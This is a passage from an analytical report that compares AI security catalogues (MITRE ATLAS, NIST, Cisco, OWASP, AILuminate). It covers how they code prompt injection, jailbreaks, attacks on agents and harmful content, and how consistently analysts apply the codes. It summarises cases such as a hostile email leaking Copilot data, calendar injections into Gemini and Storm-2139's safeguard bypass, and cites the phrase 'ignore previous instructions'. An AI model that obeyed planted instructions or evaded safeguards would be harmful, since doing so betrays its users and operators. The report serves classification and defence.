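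The catalogues don't separate these companies clearly. MITRE's definition of AML.T0024.002 describes what all three did, and only the word "adversaries" gives an analyst a reason to exclude A. It is unclear whether breaking a contract term makes B an adversary. NIST's glossary definition depends on what a company obtained. It excludes all three because none of them learned the competitor's parameters or architecture.

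NIST's parent category does depend on permission, because it defines a privacy compromise as unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information. But its examples are training data, weights, architecture and documents that a model can consult, none of which resembles an answer that the owner sells to customers. Cisco's report lists "API Query Stealing" by name only, so the analyst has to decide what counts as stealing. OWASP's heading depends on the amount of use, and all three companies used the same amount.

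MITRE could keep its definition and record permission as a separate facet with three values: allowed, forbidden by the terms, or obtained by deception. A lawyer could then look up cases like C's, while an engineer trying to detect large-scale copying could study all three. MITRE would also not have to decide whether B is an attacker before recording what it did. For now, a company that reports such a case under AML.T0024.002 should state which terms the other party broke and how it got its account, because that code covers both B and C.

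## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and attacks on agents

Writers on AI security disagree about the boundaries of prompt injection. The distinction between direct and indirect injection depends on who supplies the hostile text. The distinction between injection and jailbreaking depends on whether the text overrides the application's rules or those the model learned in safety training. Both distinctions are harder to draw when the model is part of an agent that can act as well as answer questions.

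### Direct and indirect injection

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines a direct injection as one that arrives in the user's input and an indirect injection as one that arrives in material the agent retrieves. A company can respond to a direct injection by suspending the user's account, but in an indirect injection the user is probably the victim.

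An injected prompt can affect people other than the person who typed it. In case AML.CS0060, researchers used the public chat window of Lenovo's customer service bot to expose the login session of a human support worker who later opened the conversation. MITRE classifies this as direct injection because the researchers were users of the bot, although Lenovo's staff were at risk. A similar problem arises in shared conversations, such as when one member of a group chat sends an agent a hostile message. The injection is direct for that member, but for everyone else the message is outside material that the agent has read.

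MITRE's third sub-technique, "Triggered", differs from the other two because it describes when the injected text takes effect. It covers injections set off by a user's action or some other event. A hostile email that lies unread until the user's next request is both indirect and triggered, yet MITRE lists the two as alternatives at the same level. In AML.CS0063, a case involving Google's assistant Gemini, MITRE used "Indirect" for the step where Gemini read a hostile calendar entry or email, and "Triggered" for the step where a later reply from the user activated the stored instructions.

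Some readers hardly need to distinguish indirect injection from prompt injection. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They list the two separately but say that they almost always occur together for coverage purposes. A cyber insurer may care more about whether an injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

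*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes each injection along nine dimensions, including whether the text appears in trusted or untrusted material, whether it is split into fragments, and whether an average person would recognise it as an injection. The same text can get different labels in different tasks. For example, "Forward this invoice to accounts" is an ordinary instruction if the user asked an assistant to process invoices, but it may be an injection if the user asked only for a summary.

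### Injection and jailbreak

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in September 2022, argued in a March 2024 post that jailbreaking is a different attack. He said that prompt injection targets applications that join a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. He worried that people who confused the two would dismiss injection as a way to make chatbots say embarrassing things, and would leave their applications exposed.

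*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection methods, distinguishes injections from jailbreaks in much the same way and gives examples of each. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Tricking a model that has no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) into giving forbidden information is a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override.

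The two terms describe different properties of an attack, however. *SoK: PIAtlas* defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works, so an attack can be both. Classifying attacks by whose rules the attacker overrides and by who supplies the text gives four combinations.

| Rules overridden | The user supplies the text | Someone else plants the text |
|---|---|---|
| The application's | A customer makes a support bot recommend a competitor | An email makes an assistant send out files |
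| The model's safety training | A user gets forbidden content from a model | A calendar entry makes an assistant show its user toxic content |

Text planted by someone else can therefore carry a jailbreak. The calendar example comes from the Gemini case, which MITRE tagged with a jailbreak code as well as the two injection codes.

There are good arguments that prompt injection and jailbreaks can't be separated, because attackers use many of the same tricks for both. *SoK: PIAtlas* excludes collections of jailbreak requests but keeps methods from jailbreak research, such as invented personas, because they recur in injections. MITRE's examples of jailbreak strategies include telling the model to ignore previous instructions, which is also the best-known form of injection.

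A provider may train a model to refuse a request and also state that safety rule in the system prompt. Text that defeats both is an injection as well as a jailbreak. When an attack succeeds, an outside investigator may be unable to tell which defence failed.

Researchers also disagree on whether prompt injection includes jailbreaking or is a component of it. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), OWASP's 2025 list describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. But the same paper cites a 2024 analysis of 1,405 jailbreak prompts found in the wild, which identified "prompt injection" as one of several strategies those prompts used.

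Prompt injection and jailbreaks overlap, but a catalogue still needs both categories. MITRE's definition of a jailbreak includes changing a model's weights to remove its refusals, which involves no prompt. In AML.CS0057, a group called Storm-2139 used stolen credentials to sell access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and got around its safeguards against abusive images. MITRE gave this case a jailbreak code but no injection code.

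The remedies differ too. A developer can limit the damage from an injection by giving the application access to fewer files and tools. Restricting access does little to stop a user who only wants forbidden text, because the model can produce it without tools.

### Where the catalogues put them

| Catalogue | Direct and indirect injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.000 and AML.T0051.001, under one technique | AML.T0054, a separate technique |
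| Cisco | AITech-1.1 and AITech-1.2, under Goal Hijacking | AITech-2.1, under its own objective |
| NIST | NISTAML.018 and NISTAML.015, with no shared injection category | No code of its own |
| OWASP, 2025 | Both within LLM01 | Within LLM01 |

MITRE links injection to the tactic Execution because injected text makes the system carry out the attacker's instructions. It links jailbreaking to Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation because a jailbreak gets past the model's restrictions or unlocks actions it should refuse. But MITRE's definition of direct injection also mentions generating harmful content, so either code could apply when a user gets a chatbot to write something forbidden.

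Cisco's two objectives overlap in the same way. Chang and colleagues give an example of a jailbreak that yields hate speech and one of a direct injection that yields terrorist material. A tester who obtained either kind of text would struggle to choose a code from these examples.

Cisco also repeats the same variants under different attacks. Obfuscation, or disguising the text, has separate codes under direct injection (AISubtech-1.1.2), indirect injection (AISubtech-1.2.2) and jailbreak (AISubtech-2.1.2), so an analyst counting disguised prompts has to add up all three. Cisco splits attacks involving several agents in the same way. MITRE has one technique for disguised prompts, AML.T0068, which an analyst can record alongside an injection or a jailbreak.

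NIST's index calls NISTAML.018 "Prompt Injection", but the matching section by Vassilev and colleagues is headed "Direct Prompting Attacks". The heading is the better name, because the section treats direct injection as one kind of direct prompting and also covers jailbreaks. A reader who sees only the index could reasonably think NIST had left jailbreaks out. None of the code's four parent categories separates jailbreaks from direct injection.

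These choices affect any comparison of totals. If a company records 30 injections and 20 jailbreaks, with no case in both groups, it has 30 cases under AML.T0051 but 50 under OWASP's LLM01:2025. Someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that injections had become more common.

Classifying attacks by how they work may be more useful for detection. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* describes a taxonomy that sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families by mechanism. When researchers used the taxonomy to guide their prompts to GPT-5, the model's jailbreak detection rate, or a similar measure of accuracy, rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. This result supports using detailed categories, but it doesn't establish how to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection.

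### Are attacks on agents a new category?

If the support bot could issue refunds, the text that made it recommend a competitor might instead make it pay the attacker. The attack would be much the same, but the result would be worse. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes this as "turning a text level deviation into real actions". On this view, a catalogue needs no new category for hijacked agents, though it should probably rate them as more severe.

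OWASP nevertheless published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises the ten risks in that list, and this report roughly matches them to older ones.

| Code | Risk | Nearest older risk |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Goal hijacking | Prompt injection |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Excessive agency |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Misuse of accounts and permissions |
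| ASI04 | Runtime supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain vulnerabilities |
| ASI05 | Unexpected remote code execution | Improper output handling |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Data poisoning and prompt injection |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | Forged or replayed network messages |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | Chain failures in connected systems |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust in agents | Phishing |
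| ASI10 | Rogue agents | No close match |

Most entries on the list have clear precedents. Even the proposed defences for messages between agents include digital signatures and protection against replayed messages, which network engineers have used for decades. Rogue agents are the main exception, because a misaligned agent can do harm without an attacker.

Goal hijacking is close to prompt injection but describes a later point in the attack. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) sets three conditions for recording goal hijacking (ASI01). The agent's goal must have departed from the user's request, the change must trace back to an untrusted source, and the agent's later actions must follow from the changed goal. The source could be outside text, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent. Injection is therefore a cause of goal hijacking. *Connecting the Dots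 in Agentic AI Security* (2026) also lists goal hijacking separately from direct and indirect injection.

This distinction is sound, but it makes double counting likely. A company that uses both OWASP lists will often record LLM01 and ASI01 for the same event. Leung and colleagues include the agentic risks and both kinds of injection in their 55 threats, and acknowledge that the total partly reflects how finely the catalogues divide threats. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) avoids some of this double counting by separating seven attacker goals from the routes to them. An analyst can then record data theft as the goal and injection as the route, without counting the hijacking as a separate attack.

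Memory is a stronger reason for a new entry. An ordinary injection affects the task during which the agent reads it, but one that reaches the agent's memory can affect later sessions. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares this to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. The site either returns the code in its response to a single request ("reflected") or saves the code and serves it later ("stored"). CWE puts both forms under one entry, CWE-79, so the comparison could equally support treating memory attacks as a variant of injection.

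The defences differ, though. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that controlling how information flows through a system can deal with an injection that leaves the agent unchanged. If the injection alters the agent, developers also need to control what the agent writes to memory and reuses. Tests can miss this difference. AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks and 629 security tests for agents, delivers each attack during a single task, so it can't show whether the attack survives into the next session.

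MITRE added attacks on agents to its existing matrix. Seven techniques from September 2025, AML.T0080 to AML.T0086, fall under six existing tactics. For example, poisoning an agent's memory is a form of Persistence, and finding out which tools it has is a form of Discovery. By the end of the phase that Cunningham and Dotter describe, MITRE and its partners had developed or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with agents and language models as a main focus. MITRE's choice implies that agents give attackers new methods but few new goals. Using one matrix also lets an investigator describe an attack on an agent and an ordinary network intrusion in the same record.

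Cisco's framework spreads threats to agents across its objectives. Entries with "agent" or "agentic" in their names appear under eight of the 19, including Jailbreak, Persistence and Data Privacy Violations. This is reasonable for an analyst who starts from an attacker's goal, but a developer who wants to find every threat to an agent has to search the whole framework. Chang and colleagues planned to add a separate agentic taxonomy, as they had for supply chains.

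NIST's 2025 report covers agent security in less than a page and has no codes specific to it. The 2026 draft adds a separate index for agents, which brings it closer to OWASP's approach.

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, from April 2025, classifies each failure as either "novel", meaning Microsoft had not seen it in AI systems without agents, or "existing", meaning it was already known but agents make it more important. Indirect prompt injection is listed as existing, and manipulating the flow of work between agents as novel. Judging each failure separately is a better way to decide whether agent threats are new than giving one answer for all of them, although a "novel" label will eventually go out of date.

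Hijacking an agent with hostile text belongs in the existing prompt injection category. Attacks on an agent's memory, delegated permissions and messages to other agents need their own entries, because a defence against injection alone may miss them. Those entries can go in a separate list or an existing matrix, as long as readers can find them together.

### One email, twelve codes

In case AML.CS0059, researchers showed that a hostile email could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work files and messages, to disclose confidential data. MITRE divided the case into 12 steps, each with its own code, and grouped them under eight tactics.

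| Tactic | Codes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | AML.T0065, AML.T0066, AML.T0079 | LLM Prompt Crafting; Retrieval Content Crafting; Stage Capabilities |
| Initial Access | AML.T0093 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Defense Evasion | AML.T0067, AML.T0068 | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation; LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| Persistence | AML.T0070 | RAG Poisoning |
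| Execution | AML.T0051.002 | Triggered (prompt injection) |
| Collection | AML.T0085.000 | RAG Databases |
| Exfiltration | AML.T0077, AML.T0025 | LLM Response Rendering; Exfiltration via Cyber Means |
| Impact | AML.T0048 | External Harms |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Here, the email entered the collection of documents Copilot searched.

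The case closely matches EchoLeak, which Leung and colleagues cite as a vulnerability in the same product. EchoLeak has a single CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, while ATLAS uses 12 codes for the attacker's steps. Only one of the 12 codes covers prompt injection, so a chart of all the codes would make injection look like a small part of the case, even though the later steps depended on it.

MITRE coded a similar case differently. In AML.CS0066, researchers sent a hostile email to an inbox connected to ChatGPT, and the attack took effect when the user asked for a summary of the inbox. MITRE recorded that injection as "Indirect", although both attacks took effect only at the user's next request. The choice affects searches for attacks on agents, because MITRE labels "Triggered" as applying only to agentic AI and "Indirect" as applying to both generative and agentic AI.

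The ChatGPT case also has a jailbreak code, because the attack got around a restriction on the web addresses ChatGPT could open. The Copilot case has no jailbreak code, although the researchers designed their email to evade Microsoft's filter for indirect injections. MITRE's definition of a jailbreak includes overriding "guardrails", so it could cover both cases. The narrower definition in *SoK: PIAtlas* would probably cover neither, because both restrictions seem to be part of the product rather than the model's safety training.

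Leung and colleagues also list as a threat the combination that makes leaks like this possible, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. This design weakness exists before any attacker acts, so it is not one of the 12 steps. A company that used the case record to plan its defences would have to work out for itself that removing any one of the three elements would have prevented the leak.

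## Harmful content: attack, result or policy category

A model can produce dangerous text when nobody is attacking it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take and get a dose that is far too high. A catalogue of attacks has no obvious place for that answer. If the person had used a jailbreak to make the chatbot recommend an overdose, the jailbreak would have a code, but the catalogue's compilers would still have to decide how to classify the recommendation.

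Cisco lists harmful content among its attack techniques, while MITRE records the harm as a result of an attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a separate list of content that a chatbot should not produce.

### One catalogue or two

Chang and colleagues put attacks and harmful content in one framework because attackers often combine the two. In one of their examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past content filters while also stealing proprietary training data. If a security team records the theft and a moderation team records the offensive output, they may not notice that both came from the same attack.

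A joint framework also helps testers, who could miss a jailbreak method that works for hate speech if they only asked for malware. Chang and colleagues suggest checking whether various jailbreak methods can produce each type of harmful content. Their appendix has five jailbreak variants and 25 types of content, which makes 125 combinations.

The main argument for two catalogues is that the causes and remedies differ. The painkiller answer probably came from the training data or from the way the model learned to answer, so blocking hostile prompts wouldn't prevent another answer like it. The developer might instead add a warning or refer such questions to a pharmacist. Judging the answer also takes medical knowledge, which a security team is unlikely to have.

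Content rules also vary with the law, the culture and the product. Instructions for growing cannabis may help someone commit a crime in one country but be legal to follow in another. Erotic fiction may be a selling point for one company and unacceptable in another's app for children. Password theft is a problem in all these cases, so a catalogue that lists it beside sexual content may lead readers to think that both are equally unwanted everywhere.

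These are good reasons to keep the categories apart, but an analyst can still use both to describe one event. Similarly, MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark keeps the content categories of its ordinary safety benchmark, adds prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and measures how much worse the system performs. If a chatbot gave harmful answers to 1% of the ordinary prompts and 9% of the jailbreak prompts, the jailbreaks would have raised the rate of harmful answers by eight percentage points. The AI Vulnerability Database also keeps the two apart within one scheme. Its taxonomy has separate dimensions for security, ethics and performance, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

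### Where the four main catalogues put it

Suppose a chatbot writes a racist insult. The codes depend on how this came about.

| Cause | NIST | ATLAS | Cisco | OWASP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user jailbreaks the chatbot | NISTAML.018 | AML.T0054 and a harm code | AITech-2.1 and AISubtech-15.1.9 | LLM01 |
| An outsider hides instructions in a document that the chatbot reads | NISTAML.015 or NISTAML.027 | AML.T0051.001 and a harm code | AITech-1.2 and AISubtech-15.1.9 | LLM01 |
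| Nobody attacks | Out of scope | Out of scope | AISubtech-15.1.9 | No obvious entry |

Only Cisco has a code for the insult itself, AISubtech-15.1.9 ("Hate Speech"), which is one of the 25 content types under the technique AITech-15.1 ("Harmful Content"). Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such outputs don't always result from attacks, but they define techniques as methods that adversaries use. An accidental insult therefore gets a code meant for a variant of an attack method. An executive who sees only the totals for Cisco's attacker objectives will count it as an attack.

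Because Cisco lists the 25 subjects as sub-techniques, a company could ask its chatbot plain questions about all of them, try no attacks, and truthfully report that it had tested more than a fifth of Cisco's 112 sub-techniques.

Chang and colleagues sort the 25 types into five groups. "Safety Harms and Toxicity" has 16 types, integrity has four, cybersecurity and intellectual property have two each, and privacy has one. The groups have no codes, so to count the cases in the largest group, an analyst has to match the names or know that its numbers run from 15.1.3 to 15.1.18. If Cisco added a type to that group and gave it the next free number, 15.1.26, a program that relied on the range would miss it.

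NIST classifies the insult by what the attacker did. A user who gets around the owner's restrictions commits a misuse violation, and prompt injection is the only entry in that category. If hidden instructions in a document cause the insult, it fits "Misaligned Outputs" (NISTAML.027), an integrity violation. The same insult can therefore fall into either category, and neither code is specific to hate speech. An insult produced without an attack has no code, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary.

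MITRE records harm outside the AI system under the technique "External Harms", AML.T0048, which has five sub-techniques: financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of AI intellectual property. Financial and reputational harm describe what the victim lost, while societal and user harm describe who suffered. MITRE's definition of user harm mentions financial and reputational losses, so a user's financial loss fits under both user harm and financial harm.

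None of these codes identifies the type of harmful content. In the case where researchers hid instructions for Google's Gemini in calendar invitations, MITRE coded one step as user harm (AML.T0048.003), and that step covers both toxic replies and promotions chosen by the attacker. Someone looking for cases of hate speech would have to read the descriptions.

OWASP's 2025 list has one entry about content, LLM09, "Misinformation". It covers false statements that seem credible, whether or not anyone caused them on purpose. That includes the painkiller answer but not the accidental insult, since inaccuracy isn't the problem with an insult. Chang and colleagues also describe OWASP's coverage of content safety as limited.

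### Storm-2139: one case, nine steps

The Storm-2139 case, AML.CS0057, shows why it can help to record the attack and the harm separately. According to Microsoft, some members of the group created tools to bypass its safeguards, others modified and supplied them, and users generated the forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. MITRE divided the case into nine steps.

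| Step | What MITRE recorded | Code | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developing a tool for unauthorised use | AML.T0017 | Resource Development |
| 2 | Acquiring infrastructure for the service | AML.T0008 | Resource Development |
| 3 | Setting up a proxy for other users | AML.T0079 | Resource Development |
| 4 | Using customers' exposed credentials | AML.T0012 | Initial Access |
| 5 | Sending prompts to the models | AML.T0040 | AI Model Access |
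| 6 | Getting around the safeguards | AML.T0054 | Defense Evasion |
| 7 | Generating abusive images | AML.T0088 | AI Attack Staging |
| 8 | Possible harm to the people depicted | AML.T0048.002 | Impact |
| 9 | Financial harm to the account holders | AML.T0048.000 | Impact |

The jailbreak in step 6 would have the same code if the users had wanted malware instead of images, as would the harm in step 8 if they had made the images with a model that had no safeguards. An engineer can therefore study the jailbreak alongside others that produced different content, while someone who helps victims can look for similar harm regardless of the method.

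Step 7 fits less well. MITRE codes it as AML.T0088, generating deepfakes, and lists it under AI Attack Staging, although the images were the end product rather than preparation. The code identifies the content as synthetic media, but not as sexual or made without the consent of the people depicted.

MITRE's choice of harm codes is also debatable. It files the harm to the people depicted under societal harm, which it defines as harm to the general public or to vulnerable groups. User harm seems closer because its definition refers to individual victims, although the celebrities may never have used the service. The name "user harm" probably discourages analysts from using the code for bystanders, so "individual harm" would be a better name.

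Step 8 describes harm that the images "could cause", while step 9 describes a loss that MITRE treats as having happened. As with the campaigns against Claude, the codes don't show this difference. A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, does show it. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that the framework calls actual harm a "harm event" and reasonable potential harm a "harm issue". An analyst could use such labels to leave possible harms out of a count of victims.

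In Cisco's framework, the case would probably need AISubtech-14.1.1 for the stolen credentials, AITech-2.1 for the jailbreak and AISubtech-15.1.14, "Sexual Content and Exploitation", for the images. The last code identifies the type of content, which ATLAS leaves out, but none of the codes shows who was harmed. Each code also belongs to a different objective, so a count of cases by objective would include this one three times.

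### Schemes made for content

Companies that test or filter a chatbot's answers often use schemes that cover only content. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the MLCommons safety benchmark, which has 12 "hazards" in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
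- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

An organisation can leave out either of the two contextual hazards if it doesn't apply to its product. The other ten are meant as a minimum for every country. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says the hazards centre on activities that are usually illegal in most places. That focus reduces disagreements between countries, but it doesn't fit the contextual hazards well, since pornography and casual legal advice are lawful in many places.

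*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how the team refined the category definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts during ten weeks of work on an early version. The team tried to make the categories mutually exclusive and compared them with those of 17 other taxonomies. The working group behind version 1.0 chose its hazards by consensus. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons still lists 12 categories.

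The AIR 2024 taxonomy, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, has far more categories because it is based on existing rules. It collects the risks named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies, and sorts them into four levels, with 314 categories at the lowest. This suits a lawyer who wants to know which rules mention a type of content. But the categories reflect policies written by 2024, so they can go out of date when a policy changes, even if the models stay the same.

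A guard model checks another model's prompts or answers for forbidden content. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes one with seven categories, C1 to C7. Its developers grouped AILuminate's 12 hazards so that each category would have enough training examples. They can translate a verdict back into AILuminate's hazards, but they lose some detail. If one category covered both hate and defamation, a flagged insult would be labelled as both. The developers leave prompt injection and jailbreaks to other models with their own taxonomy.

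| Scheme | Categories at each level | How the compilers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's content types | 5, 25 | Review of research, datasets, standards and filtering products |
| AILuminate | 3, 12 | Consensus in an open working group |
| AIR 2024 | 4, 16, 45, 314 | Government and company policies |
| Guard model | 7 | Grouping AILuminate's hazards, with two categories extended |

AILuminate's hazards have no single agreed set of codes. The guard model's developers number them S1 to S12, with S6 for specialised advice. The documentation of ai-blackteam, a testing tool, uses three-letter codes, such as "hte" for hate and "ncr" for nonviolent crimes. The tool also maps system prompt leaks to AILuminate's privacy hazard. Ghosh and colleagues define that hazard as sensitive personal information, which a system prompt seldom contains, so the mapping puts a security problem in a category meant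 for personal information.

Categories with similar names can also cover different content. Instructions for making an illegal handgun would presumably fall under Cisco's "Weapons / CBRN Risks" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Ghosh and colleagues list the illegal manufacture of firearms under nonviolent crimes and reserve "indiscriminate weapons" for weapons that can kill many people at once. A company that compared its weapons results under the two schemes would be comparing results from different sets of questions.

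Where a catalogue draws the boundary around sexual content can affect how a company tests its product. AILuminate puts the sharing of intimate images without consent under sex-related crimes, separate from ordinary sexual content. A company that sells erotic fiction can therefore switch off the sexual content hazard and still test for the kind of abuse in the Storm-2139 case. Cisco combines sexual content and exploitation in AISubtech-15.1.14, so the same company would have to split that entry itself.

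AILuminate's graders don't have to decide which hazard an answer falls under. Each test prompt belongs to one of 12 hazards, but an answer fails if it is unacceptable under any of them. This simplifies grading, but it also means that the results for a hazard presumably show how the chatbot handled prompts about that subject, not how often it produced that kind of content.

### Testing Cisco's boundaries

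Chang and colleagues define only some of their 25 content types, so an analyst often has to infer the boundaries from the names. Two entries might differ in someone's intent, in whether the content is true, or in its audience.

"Disinformation" (15.1.5) differs from "Hallucinations / Misinformation" (15.1.19) in intent, at least in the usual sense of the words. Suppose polling stations close at 8 p.m. and a chatbot writes that they close at 6 p.m. This is disinformation if a campaigner asked for the false time to keep opponents at home, and misinformation if a voter asked an honest question and the chatbot got the answer wrong. The statement is false in both cases and voters may read it in either, so neither truth nor audience distinguishes the two categories.

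A filter that checks only the chatbot's answer can't tell disinformation from misinformation. An investigator may not be able to either if someone planted the false time in a web page to deceive people and the chatbot repeated it when prompted by a voter who had no such intent. Cisco would have to specify whose intent counts. The choice also changes the group totals, because Cisco puts disinformation in "Safety Harms and Toxicity" and misinformation in the integrity group.

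Under Ghosh and colleagues' rule for specialised advice, graders check whether an answer about voting, health, law or money includes a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate. This is much easier to apply than a rule based on intent or truth, but it gives some odd results. A correct closing time with no disclaimer or link to an official source would fail, while the dangerous painkiller dose could pass if the chatbot told the user to ask a doctor.

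"Scams and Deception" (15.1.12) overlaps with "Spam / Scam / Social Engineering Generation" (18.1.1), which belongs to the objective for system misuse. If a criminal gets a model to write a fake message from a bank, both codes fit, because 15.1.12 describes the text and 18.1.1 describes what the criminal is doing with the model. Intent separates the codes only when there is no fraud. A company might request the same message to train its staff, and only 15.1.12 would apply. The message is false in both cases, so checking whether it is true doesn't help to separate the codes.

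Cisco could separate the two codes more clearly by audience, using 15.1.12 when a chatbot deceives its own user and 18.1.1 when the user intends the text for someone else. The fake bank message would then have only one of these codes, though it might still fit "Cyber Abuse" (15.1.2), which includes social engineering methods. The message needs only one category in AILuminate, which groups fraud, scams and hacking under nonviolent crimes.

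Personal data has its own content type, AISubtech-15.1.25, and can also fall under "Data Exfiltration / Exposure" (AITech-8.2). Who receives the data distinguishes the two better than intent does, since information can get out through an attack or by accident. A hospital's assistant works as intended when it shows a patient's record to the patient's doctor, but it exposes the data when it shows the record to another patient. A filter that looks for health information may flag both answers under AISubtech-15.1.25, although only the second belongs under AITech-8.2.

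Whether an answer is true matters in one situation, when it may look like personal data. If a model invents a home address for a real person, nothing has leaked. Recording this under 8.2 would be a mistake and could lead the company to waste days looking for a breach. The company might still have to deal with the consequences if someone turned up at the address.

Many of these overlaps would do less harm if Cisco treated the 15.1 codes as a separate facet that describes only the content. For the email assistant that sent out confidential files, an analyst could record indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2) as the method, exfiltration through an agent's tools (AISubtech-8.2.3) as the route, and personal data (AISubtech-15.1.25) as the content. The painkiller answer, which involved no attack, would have only a content code, so a company could include it in its safety figures without reporting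 it as an attack.

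## Whether different people assign the same code

Two trained analysts using Cisco's framework to code last year's incidents could classify the same fake bank message differently. One might choose "Scams and Deception" and the other "Spam / Scam / Social Engineering Generation", and both could defend their choice. If this happens often, the totals depend on who did the coding, and an apparent rise in scams may only reflect a change of analysts.

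Howard and Longstaff's test of repeatability is meant to catch this problem. Analysts sometimes disagree because one is careless or lacks information. But if careful analysts with the same evidence keep disagreeing about which of the same two entries applies, the compiler probably hasn't made the difference between them clear. High agreement doesn't prove that a catalogue is good, since analysts would always agree if its only entry were "AI attack".

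### Measuring agreement

Two people who code at random will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

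For example, two analysts sort 100 incidents into prompt injections and jailbreaks, and each analyst uses each code 50 times. By chance, both would choose "prompt injection" for 25% of the incidents and "jailbreak" for another 25%, so Pₑ is 50%. If they agree on 80 incidents, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

If each analyst had chosen "injection" 90 times, the same 80% agreement would consist of 80 injections and no jailbreaks. Chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the analysts would have done slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.11.

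By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". Some researchers instead use *Krippendorff's alpha*, a similar measure that also works with missing answers or more than two coders, and they often look for an alpha of at least 0.80.

### Agreement at each level

If each entry has one parent, coders who agree on the entry also agree on the parent. Percentage agreement therefore can't fall when an analyst compares parents instead of entries. Kappa may not rise, because having fewer categories also increases the agreement expected by chance.

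Suppose a small catalogue has two parent categories: prompt injection, divided into direct and indirect, and privacy attacks, divided into membership inference and model inversion. Two analysts code the same 100 incidents. Each analyst assigns every entry 25 times, and they agree on 60 incidents. Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is 0.47. If 30 of their 40 disagreements are between entries with the same parent, they agree on the parent for 90 incidents. Chance agreement at that level is 50%, so kappa rises to 0.8.

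If the 40 disagreements were scattered at random instead, only about 13 would be between entries with the same parent, and kappa for the parents would still be 0.47. A clear rise in kappa from entries to parents therefore means that coders mostly confuse entries with the same parent, and that the definitions of those entries need work.

Coders tend to confuse neighbouring entries because their definitions are similar and reports often leave out the detail that separates them. For example, a news story may report that hostile text reached a chatbot without identifying who put it there. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) provides a rough illustration from web security. Its experts agreed perfectly when they first sorted attacks into six broad classes, but when they judged whether an attacker had disguised the attack, kappa was only 0.40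 in one batch and 0.61 in another. This isn't a clean test because disguise is a separate question, not a subdivision of the six classes.

A team can report agreement at every level by coding each incident once at the finest level, then shortening the codes one level at a time and recalculating kappa at each. This doesn't work for entries with several parents, such as prompt injection in NIST's index.

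Many of the most specific entries are reported too rarely to test whether different people assign them consistently. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 85% of ATT&CK's sub-techniques had never appeared in reports from any of 22 major industry sources.

### People coding AI incidents

For *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two researchers sorted incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, by application area and ethical issue. Their alpha averaged 0.94 across all categories but was only 0.43 for "AI recruitment", because one coder had put automated dismissals of employees there and the other had put them under "AI supervision". Someone who saw only the average would miss this disagreement, which one sentence in the coding guide could have settled.

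*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators had applied the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's harm framework to 214 incidents in that database. Repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Paeth and colleagues give no kappa, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

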